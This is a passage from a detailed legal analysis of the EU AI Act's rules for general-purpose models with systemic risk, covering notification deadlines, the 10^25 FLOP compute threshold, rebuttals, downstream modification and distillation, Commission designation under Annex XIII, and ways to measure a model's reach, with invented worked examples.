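With these details, the AI Office could repeat the calculation itself. They suggest Meta's paper on Llama 3 as a model for such documentation, although it lacks a training timetable and full information on the training data. They also mention Chan's (2024) proposal that providers predict a model's test results before full training. Poor predictions would show that a provider did not understand how its model would behave, and the regulator could then impose further requirements.

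### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

For many large developers, a notification also starts a deadline under the voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

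The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to its safety chapter to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must confirm this framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission or two weeks before it places the model on the market, whichever is earlier. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted version within five business days of confirming the framework.

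If a company notifies before training, the four-week limit will almost always come first. A company new to the class would then have to finish its framework within the first weeks of the run. This gives it a small incentive to notify late, which works against the purpose of early notice. Established developers have less to gain from waiting because they only need to keep an existing framework up to date.

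The four-week deadline does not apply to companies that have not signed. They must still show by other means that they fulfil their duties, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The safety chapter also requires forecasts. Signatories divide systemic risks into tiers and describe the safeguards they would need at each one. For every risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. A company whose models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate a 30% chance of reaching the third by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028.

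Samwald and colleagues accept date ranges as well as probabilities. Companies may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other providers, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code states that information about future developments may change, so a company would probably not breach it just because an honest forecast turned out wrong.

These forecasts concern risk rather than legal status. Better post-training can move a model to a higher tier with hardly any extra compute, and a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP may not reach a new tier. Still, a company can use the compute log it keeps for Article 52 to schedule some of its risk evaluations. The Code requires lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, and companies may define those points by training compute.

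### A calendar for one run

In this invented example, a company reserves 8,192 H100 chips for 60 days, 50 for pre-training and 10 for post-training. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 2.8×10^23 FLOP a day, so the expected total is 1.7×10^25 FLOP. The company has signed the safety chapter and has never had a systemic-risk model. It plans to release the model in the EU on 6 December 2027.

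| Date in 2027 | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | Managers approve the compute budget | The two weeks begin, on a cautious reading |
| 16 August | Engineers finish the estimate | The two weeks begin, if the company counts from the estimate |
| 23 August | – | Last day to notify, counted from the budget |
| 27 August | The company commits the chips and fixes the configuration | The point that Erben and colleagues prefer |
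| 30 August | The company notifies the Commission | Last day to notify, counted from the estimate |
| 6 September | Pre-training starts | – |
| 27 September | The company confirms its framework | Four weeks after the notification |
| 4 October | The AI Office has access to the framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 11 October | Compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The presumption applies, and with it the systemic-risk duties |
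| 25 October | Pre-training ends | Last day to notify, if only the actual crossing counted |
| 4 November | Post-training ends | – |
| 22 November | – | The Code's other limit for the framework, two weeks before release |
| 6 December | Release | – |

The last day to notify falls between 23 August and 25 October, depending on what "known" means. The company in the table follows the order in the Guidelines, but it would be a week late if the Commission counted from the approval of the budget. It could avoid this problem by notifying on 23 August, and its framework would then be due on 20 September. Two weeks is only the outer limit, so a company that waits 14 days after finishing its estimate could have trouble showing that it acted "without delay".

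### How a provider contests the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provision covers a model that "meets that requirement", meaning that it has high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, a provider therefore could not use this procedure to argue that its model lacks those capabilities.

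In its Guidelines, the European Commission reads the article more generously and accepts that a provider can show the absence of systemic risk by showing that its model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. It reasons that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose it. This will be the more promising argument for most models near the threshold.

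#### Evidence and burden of proof

The provider should include what it knows at the time of notification about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data, the tools it will use, and the length of text it can handle. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

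Erben and colleagues point out that a provider will struggle to make its case before training, when the model does not yet exist. They suggest comparing it with existing models that have a similar design or purpose. The Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", so if a provider notifies early, the Commission may give little weight to the progress rivals will make before the release.

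The burden of proof is on the provider, and the standard is high. The European Commission will ask whether the provider has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52, suggests that a provider cannot succeed by raising a reasonable doubt or pointing to one weak benchmark score. The evidence must plainly show that the model is not among the best. A provider that loses a close case could argue in court that the Commission applied a stricter test than the Act allows, though the Commission could reply that Article 52(3) already calls for the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of risk.

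#### Why safeguards do not count

A provider can also admit that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for this argument. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and adds a filter to block any that the model doesn't refuse. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the underlying risk, and the company must keep assessing and reducing it. The safeguards count towards that duty. If they could take a model out of the systemic-risk class, the company would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

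What counts as a mitigation is not always obvious. A provider might remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data so that the model never learns much about them. This is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the relevant evidence on capabilities. The provider would do better to present test results showing that the model lacks the ability than to describe the filtering as a safeguard. Even then, weakness in one field would not show that the model as a whole is less capable than the most advanced models.

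The Guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. Because mitigations are excluded, a provider would have to rely on other characteristics of the model, such as ones that prevent it from significantly affecting the EU market.

#### The decision and its effects

Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must let the provider respond. The provider receives the draft decision and may see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material. This follows from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A provider that notified before training may have better evidence than its original forecasts by the time the draft arrives, and it would make sense to submit the new results then. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

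Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a provider's arguments, and filing them does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so a provider that waits five months for a favourable decision after crossing the threshold has to comply for those five months.

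This gives providers a reason to notify early. According to the European Commission's FAQ, if a provider's arguments fail, its duties start when the model "meets the compute threshold". In the calendar above, that happens on 11 October, six weeks after the notification. If the Commission accepted the provider's arguments within those six weeks, the duties might never begin. But the provider would have to persuade the Commission with forecasts alone, for a model that had completed at most five weeks of training.

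#### Why the Commission can reopen an acceptance

An acceptance relies on facts, some of which may be predictions, so the Commission will require the provider to notify it again if those facts change substantially or the provider learns that they will. The provider must also do so if it emerges that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection.

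Suppose a provider forecasts an average score of 55% on a set of benchmarks where the best models reach 85%, and the Commission accepts its arguments. If the finished model scores 80%, the main reason for accepting them no longer holds. The provider has to notify again even if it made the forecast in good faith. The Guidelines don't give a separate deadline for this second notification, so the provider would be wise to notify within the usual two weeks.

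Progress by rivals would not normally require a new notification, since it only puts the model further behind. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII after accepting the provider's arguments against the presumption.

### A model just above the threshold and far behind the best

The rebuttal seems well suited to a company that plans a model with 1.1×10^25 FLOP in January 2027 and expects it to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the best models have kept improving at the same rate since GPT-5, the new model would be about 1.3 units behind them on the capability index that Ho and colleagues built.

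The company's compute also helps its case, because it exceeds the threshold by only 10% and the largest known training run used about 45 times as much. Erben and colleagues think the threshold already covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also had stronger models in mind. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they describe the systemic-risk duties as applying to providers of "the most advanced models on the EU market", such as OpenAI's o3. Their description does not bind the Commission, but it matches the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

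The Commission could object that exceptions should be rare. Many of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the threshold must be well behind the best by now. If a few benchmark tables were enough to remove each of them from the class, the presumption would have little effect. The company can answer that this follows from the Act, which combines a fixed compute threshold with a rising standard of capability and does not limit the number of exceptions.

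The argument should succeed if the company has results from the finished model on a broad set of current benchmarks, obtained with good tools and ample time to reason. A gap of 1.3 units is more than twice the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and it is hard to see what "manifestly" could mean if that were not enough. The outcome is less certain if the company has only forecasts. If its forecast were half a unit too low, the gap would still be about 0.8, but the Commission would have to trust the company's method and its plans for post-training.

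The company's case could be considerably weaker if it distils the model from a much stronger one or relies on intensive reinforcement learning, because the low compute figure is then a poor guide to capability. The company should not emphasise its compute in these cases, and should wait for test results before expecting the Commission to agree.

Until the Commission decides, the company should prepare to comply as if its arguments will be rejected. If it has signed the Code, its framework is due four weeks after the notification, whether or not it has filed arguments.

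As of December 2026, no provider appears to have disclosed a notification, and no decision to accept or reject a rebuttal appears to be public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but no list seems to have appeared. Providers may well have sent notifications that are not public, since the duty to notify has applied since August 2025 and the Commission has to protect their trade secrets. For now, providers seem to have no public precedent showing how large a gap the Commission has accepted.

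### If the provider does not notify

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that its provider has not notified, it may designate the model under Article 52(1). According to the Commission, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the designation. The provider may therefore find that it has been in breach of Article 55 for months, as well as having missed the notification.

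The Commission may also fine the provider under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could thus in theory be fined up to three quarters of its annual turnover, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission may reduce a fine for companies that have followed the Code.

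A provider that fails to notify the Commission also loses procedural rights. It has to present its arguments against classification "with its notification", so without one it has no obvious occasion to present them. The Act's reassessment procedure may not help either, because it covers designations under Article 52(4), not those that follow a missed notification. A provider that discovers its mistake should therefore submit a late notification, with its arguments, before the Commission acts.

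The Commission said in the Guidelines that, once its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A provider that should have notified in August 2025 and still had not a year later is clearly at risk of a fine. One that notified several months late, but before August 2026, seems at much less risk.

The Commission can learn of unreported models in several ways. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the providers. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, can also send the Commission a qualified alert.

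The AI Office can also request information directly from providers. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

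None of these requests is known to concern a missed notification. But the AI Office can use the same power to ask for a model's training compute. A provider that understates the figure in its reply risks a separate fine for incorrect or misleading information.

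## Further training and modification after the first estimate

A provider does not have to notify the Commission when it releases a model that is below 10^25 FLOP, but it may have to do so after further training. Another company that trains the model further may also become a provider itself. The AI Act contains little on either situation, so most of the detail comes from the Guidelines.

### One model, many versions

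The Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins. Developers constantly derive new versions from old ones, for example by merging weights, distillation or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). Because this makes models hard to tell apart, the European Commission defines a single model broadly. It treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model.

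If a company spends six months on more reinforcement learning and sells the result as a new version with a new name, the Commission still treats it as the same model, with one compute total. A new large pre-training run starts a new model, but the new model's total includes the compute used to produce any weights the company reuses.

Small updates can therefore together take a model past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company releases a model at 8×10^24 FLOP and adds a 3×10^23 FLOP update every month. The seventh update brings the total to 1.01×10^25 FLOP. If the company approved a year of such updates at once, it could foresee the crossing from that day and should not wait until the seventh update to notify the Commission.

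Some models could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without any scheduled update. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that a model may keep learning from its users' data and feedback. A model at 9.5×10^24 FLOP that used 10^22 FLOP a day for this training would reach the threshold after 50 days. A chatbot that only remembers a user's preferences adds no training compute, because the stored preferences change only the model's input.

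The Guidelines do not specify how to count versions that branch off from the same base. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP, then uses another 10^24 each to make separate versions for law, medicine and programming. The total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, although no version benefits from more than 9×10^24. The same-model rule supports the higher figure. But the Commission's general rule counts compute that contributes to capabilities, and training the legal version adds nothing to the medical one. The lower figure fits the purpose of the threshold better, unless the provider later merges the versions.

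### Whether compute after release counts

Recital 111 seems to contradict this approach, because it refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training compute used after release therefore doesn't count, so a model released at 8×10^24 FLOP would stay at that figure however much further training it received.

This would give providers certainty, but it would also make the threshold easy to avoid. A company could release a weak version early, do most of its training afterwards, and never come under the presumption. It is also unclear when the count would end, because the Act defines "placing on the market" but not "deployment", and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it.

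The wording does not require this result. Article 51(2), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, covers the computation used for a model's training and sets no cut-off date, and a recital cannot narrow an article. The word "includes" also leaves room for compute that the recital does not mention. A provider normally trains an update before deploying it, so the compute for the update arguably falls within the recital. The phrase "prior to deployment" may be meant only to exclude the compute a model uses to answer questions.

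The Commission has the better argument. Its instruction to monitor compute throughout a model's life would make little sense otherwise, though the Court of Justice could still disagree.

### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Here the Commission applies a principle from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

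The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is in paragraph 63 of the July 2025 text of the Guidelines, although cross-references in the same document point to paragraph 60.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission replaces it with the relevant threshold. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

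If training the original model took 8×10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2.67×10^24 FLOP without passing the one-third threshold. A modifier that can't work out the original compute faces the lower limit, which allows only an eightieth of that amount. Estimating the original compute from the number of parameters and training tokens is therefore worthwhile. Original providers have to tell downstream companies about a model's architecture and parameters, but the European Commission does not list compute among the information they must share.

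#### Why the test is relative

Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Fine-tuning on a trillion tokens takes about 6×10^22 FLOP for a dense model with 10 billion parameters and 6×10^23 FLOP for one with 100 billion. Under a fixed limit, the company that fine-tuned the larger model could become a provider while the other did not, whereas under a relative test both would have the same status.

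For a dense model, the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D reduces the test to a comparison of token counts. P is the same before and after the modification, so the modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. A modifier that freezes nearly all the parameters needs only about two thirds as much compute per token, so it could use up to 7.5 trillion.

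Few modifications reach the one-third threshold. DeepSeek's post-training for R1 used an estimated 20% of the total compute, or about a quarter as much as the training before it, so it would have fallen below the threshold even if another company had done it. The Commission accepts that few modifiers may meet the test today and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

#### How firm the one-third mark is

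The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, treats a significant change to the model as the main test of whether a modifier becomes a provider, and one third of the original model's training compute as a rule of thumb. The Commission's FAQ reads more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of that compute.

The difference matters for dangerous changes that use little compute. A company might train a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks, using far less than 1% of the original compute. This could significantly change the systemic risk, so the company might be a provider under the Guidelines, but it would not be one under the FAQ. The Guidelines are the fuller statement of the Commission's position, so a company that makes such a change should not rely on its low compute to avoid being a provider.

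#### What the modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. This follows from recital 109 of the Act. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

If the original model is already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. For an original model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, this applies once the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

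The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. The Guidelines do not expressly limit the modifier's systemic-risk duties to the changes it makes, and it would be hard to test those changes separately from the rest of the model.

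### Three changes to the same model

Suppose a model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and is not in the systemic-risk class. One third of its training compute is about 2.67×10^24 FLOP. The table shows how the Guidelines apply to three possible changes, assuming that all the added compute is used to update parameters.

| Who trains it further | Added FLOP | Share of original | New total | Who must notify |
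|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own provider | 2.3×10^24 | 29% | 1.03×10^25 | The provider |
| Another company | 3×10^24 | 38% | 1.1×10^25 | The modifier |
| Another company | 2.3×10^24 | 29% | 1.03×10^25 | Probably nobody |

#### The provider adds 2.3×10^24

For the original provider, only the total training compute matters. On the 4,096 chips from the earlier examples, the extra training takes about 17 days and crosses the threshold on the 15th day. If managers approve the training on the day it starts, the notification is due just before the crossing. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the Guidelines themselves, providers must submit notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND. The Commission's summary of the obligations lists an email address instead, so a provider should check the current instructions.

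The provider then has systemic-risk duties for a model that customers already use. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it can meet only the safety framework deadline that falls four weeks after the notification, because the deadline counted back from the release has already passed. The old version, at 8×10^24 FLOP, apparently also becomes a model with systemic risk, because the Commission treats both versions as one model.

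#### Another company adds 3×10^24

This company passes the one-third threshold, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. Its total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP includes the compute used to train the weights it started from, so the ordinary presumption in Article 51(2) applies. The company contributed only 27% of that compute but has all the systemic-risk duties, while the original developer has none.

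The company's status also depends on someone else's estimate of the original model's training compute. If that estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP is accurate only to within 30%, one third of the true figure could be anywhere from 1.9×10^24 to 3.5×10^24 FLOP, so the company can't be sure whether it is a provider.

How the compute was used can also matter. For models outside the class, the Commission's definition of training compute covers only parameter updates. If the company spent 5×10^23 of its 3×10^24 FLOP on generating private synthetic data, it seems that only 2.5×10^24 would count towards the one-third test. That would put the company below the threshold, although the cumulative total would still be 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

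#### Another company adds 2.3×10^24

The modified model is now above the threshold, but the company that modified it is not a provider under the indicative test. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify. The original developer is still the provider of its own model, which remains at 8×10^24 FLOP. It did not commission the extra training and may not know about it.

That leaves the modifier as the only company that might plausibly have to notify. It could be a provider despite the indicative test, because the modification arguably changed the model's systemic risk significantly by bringing it under the presumption. A court might also look only at the Act and find that a company that trains a model further and sells it under its own name has "developed" it. But 29% more compute may have changed the model very little, and if every crossing counted as a significant change, the one-third test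 would serve no purpose for models near the threshold. On the Commission's current approach, the better view is that nobody has to notify. The modifier should still ask the AI Office, since a court could disagree and the Commission may act on its own initiative.

This gap exists only if the original model took more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP to train. If the original took C FLOP, the total crosses the threshold when the modifier adds more than 10^25 − C, and the modifier becomes a provider when it adds more than C/3. These amounts are equal at C = 7.5×10^24, and below that, any modification large enough to cross the threshold also makes the modifier a provider. Above it, the gap widens as C approaches the threshold. At 9.9×10^24, a modifier could add anything between 10^23 and 3.3×10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold without becoming a provider.

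The answer may also depend on who controls the weights, which the Commission considers an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights. If the original provider kept control in this way, the extra training might count as its own, and it would then have to notify the Commission.

The Guidelines do not say whether to add together the compute from repeated modifications. A company could add 2×10^24 FLOP this year and 2×10^24 the next, staying below the one-third threshold each time. Combining the two seems right if the same company made both modifications, since it could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting up its training. It is harder to justify if different companies made them.

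### Distilled versions

Two parts of the Guidelines conflict when a provider distils its own model. The annex excludes the parent's training compute from the student's total. But the Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, which suggests that parent and student can be the same model. In the earlier example, the parent at 5×10^25 FLOP and the student at 10^24 FLOP would then both be in the systemic-risk class.

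The argument for treating the parent and student as one model is strongest when the student starts from some of the parent's weights. The compute used to train those weights counts anyway. The argument is weaker when the provider trains a new, smaller network from scratch on the parent's outputs, because that training could be a large pre-training run of its own, which would start a new model. If every student inherited its parent's status, the exclusion in the annex would also be of little use to providers that distil their own models.

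The annex's wording does not resolve the conflict. It applies the exclusion "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which, read literally, would let a provider leave out a model's own pre-training compute after using the model to teach itself. That can't be the intention, because compute that updates a model's parameters always counts.

The student's status may also depend on who trains it. If a competitor trained an identical student from scratch on the parent's outputs, the same-model rule would not apply, because the competitor did not develop the parent. The competitor would be the provider of a new model with 10^24 FLOP, which would fall outside the systemic-risk class unless its capabilities brought it in. This difference is awkward but not absurd, because the parent's developer already has the information and test results needed to assess the student's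 risks.

If parent and student were treated as one model, a company that kept a very large model in-house and sold only its students would also be placing the large model on the market. Until the Commission clarifies the point, a provider should assume that a student it distils from a systemic-risk model is also a systemic-risk model.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Compute is only indirect evidence of whether a modification has significantly changed a model. In another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose directly comparing how the original and modified models behave.

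Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile. It uses the four domains in a companion study, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Evaluators rate test tasks by how demanding they are in each domain and use the model's results to estimate its level. They then add up the differences between the two models, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

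d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. If a modification raises comprehension by 0.5 and reasoning by 1.0, the distance is 1.5. If a second modification raises reasoning by another 0.5, the distance from the original is 2.0, the sum of the two steps. This makes the measure useful for a series of small modifications, but the steps no longer add up if a later modification reverses an earlier one.

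The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the original and modified models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. If both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, expected agreement is about 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

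The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model might answer every question up to a certain difficulty as before but do much better on harder ones. Its answers would then look similar overall, even though its capability level had risen sharply. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their broad abilities. They regard the threshold for either method as a policy choice and do not set one, and they report no trials on modified models.

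#### How this compares with the compute test

A behavioural test could help decide whether the company that adds 2.3×10^24 FLOP should count as a provider. The company would have a weak case that it was not one if the training greatly changed the model's behavioural profile, but there would be little reason to burden it if the profile barely changed. The test could also detect large changes made with little compute.

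Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may leave its capabilities unchanged, so both the capability profile and the compute test could miss the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) to the profile, but leave this for future work. They also do not examine which modifications would bring a model into the systemic-risk class.

A further limitation is that a modifier can measure behaviour only after at least some of the training, whereas it can estimate compute before it starts. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to set reliable limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

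They also differ from the Commission on a provider's own updates. In their framework, a provider's update could create a new model if it changed behaviour enough, because it does not matter who modifies the model. Under the Guidelines, the updated model remains the same model. The compute total would be the same either way, since a new model would inherit the compute behind its weights, but it would need its own documentation.

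Behavioural tests could still show whether one third is a sensible threshold. The Commission chose it because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline tests in which researchers would modify several models with one method, vary the compute, data and other settings, and measure how much the capability profiles change. If compute predicted the change well, regulators could use the results to set a compute limit. They would probably need different limits for different methods, because some methods need less compute than others to change a model, and because removing an ability is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not consider compute a suitable measure for quantisation, so regulators would have to use another, such as the number of bits.

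## Designation by the Commission, reassessment, and leaving the class

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute never reaches 10^25 FLOP. The Commission decides when to do this, and it can rely on facts other than compute, such as how many companies use the model.

### Two kinds of designation

The AI Act uses the word "designate" for two different decisions. Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the high-impact models. The provider has done nothing wrong. Under Article 52(1), the Commission designates a model that presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified. The European Commission describes the consequences in its Guidelines:

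| | Article 52(4) | Article 52(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | The provider failed to notify |
| Duties begin | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Fine for the missed notification | No | Possible |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Yes | No |

Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March 2027 and its provider does not notify the Commission. If the Commission designates the model on 1 October, the provider will already have had systemic-risk duties for seven months. If the Commission also designates a model with 6×10^24 FLOP under Article 52(4) that day, that provider's systemic-risk duties only begin then.

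The efficient developer from the first section, which matched the best models with 8×10^24 FLOP, falls between the two. Article 52(1) does not mention a breach of the duty to notify, so its wording could cover this model. But the Guidelines limit designation under Article 52(1) to providers that breached that duty, and in the Commission's view this developer never had it. The Commission would therefore have to use Article 52(4), and the developer's duties would start with the decision. The Commission would have trouble fining the developer for any earlier period, because the developer had followed the Guidelines.

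### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

When deciding whether to designate a model under Article 52(4) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act assigns these criteria no weights, and under Recital 111 the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of them. A provider therefore cannot calculate a score and can only track each criterion and watch for several moving in the same direction.

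| Point | Criterion | What the provider can record | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Total and active parameters | Not for an unchanged model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Training tokens, sources and filtering | No |
| (c) | Training compute, or its cost, duration and energy use | The compute log, invoices and power records | No |
| (d) | Types of input and output | Each new type, such as images or biological sequences | Only if the provider removes one |
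| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and tools | Regular tests against the current best models | Yes, relative to rivals |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach | Registered business users established in the EU | Unclear |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Accounts and monthly active users | Yes |

The first three points describe the scale of training, and a provider needs most of these figures for its technical documentation anyway. The substitutes in point (c) matter most to outsiders, because they let the Commission estimate undisclosed compute from the cost, duration or electricity use of training. Point (b) covers the quality of the data set as well as its size, which could count towards designating a model distilled from a much stronger one.

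Point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, but Annex XIII does not set any. The annex names biological sequences as an example, so a provider that adds them to a language model should expect attention even if the extra training was small.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of the annex, point (e) covers test scores as well as how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The European Commission says in a FAQ on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A provider could therefore change its position without any training, by giving a released model a web browser and the ability to run code. It makes sense to repeat the capability tests whenever the model gets a significant new tool.

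#### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Only point (f) sets a numerical threshold: the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission still has to weigh the other six and decide whether to put the model in the class.

The provider can forecast this figure the same way it forecasts compute. If there were 4,000 registered business users in the EU and the number grew by 8% a month, it would reach 10,000 after ln(2.5)/ln(1.08) months, or about a year.

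The count itself is harder because the Act does not define a registered business user, and "made available to" is not the same as "used by". If a cloud platform with 50,000 European business customers adds the model to its catalogue, then on a literal reading the model would pass 10,000 that day, even if only 300 customers ever try it. A narrower count would include only businesses that signed up for the model. A provider should keep both figures and make sure its contracts with platforms entitle it to the data.

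The phrase "has been made available" also suggests a running total of users. On that reading, the presumption still applies to a model that once had 12,000 business users, even after most of them leave. However, people can use openly downloadable models without registering with anyone, so such a model could be very widely used and never trigger the presumption.

Point (g) covers registered end-users and has neither a number nor an express limit to the EU.

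### Measuring reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, tries to make these two criteria measurable for a regulator. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting readers would put every internet user within reach of every major model.

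Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A model that tends to argue against regulating AI, or that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, has little effect on any one person. If millions use it, the small effects add up, even if the model is not among the best. They think these harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, which could in theory be catastrophic, but are almost certainly happening already.

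#### The proposed measures

For a chatbot or app, they would count registered users who send more than N requests to the model in a period T, such as a month. Where people can use the model without an account, they would count unique IP addresses instead, which is less exact because one person may use several. For access through a programming interface (API), they would count accounts that make more than N requests. They leave N and the final threshold for later calibration, but expect the relevant number of users to be in the millions.

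The number of API accounts alone can be very misleading, because one account may belong to a company whose own app serves many people. Röttger and colleagues would therefore add up figures from every company that offers the model, whether or not that company developed it. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 600,000 monthly users in the EU, and 2,000 accounts use the model through its API, including one that belongs to a company whose homework app has 900,000 users. The developer can count only 602,000 users, but adding the app company's figure brings the total to 1,502,000. This total wrongly includes the app company's account as a user and probably counts some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect such errors to be negligible.

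Companies with few users would not have to report. The others would send the regulator a monthly file with one line per model until they could show that they had fallen below the reporting threshold.

The study rejects two easier methods. Downloads, search volumes and social media mentions show that a model is popular but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on.

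These arguments are convincing, and they show how little the Commission can find out alone. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the AI Act allows the reporting they propose. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, so it may not cover a company that only hosts someone else's model. The monthly counts also treat each version as a separate model, but under the Guidelines a provider's later versions are the same model, and their users should be combined.

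#### Whether reach alone is enough

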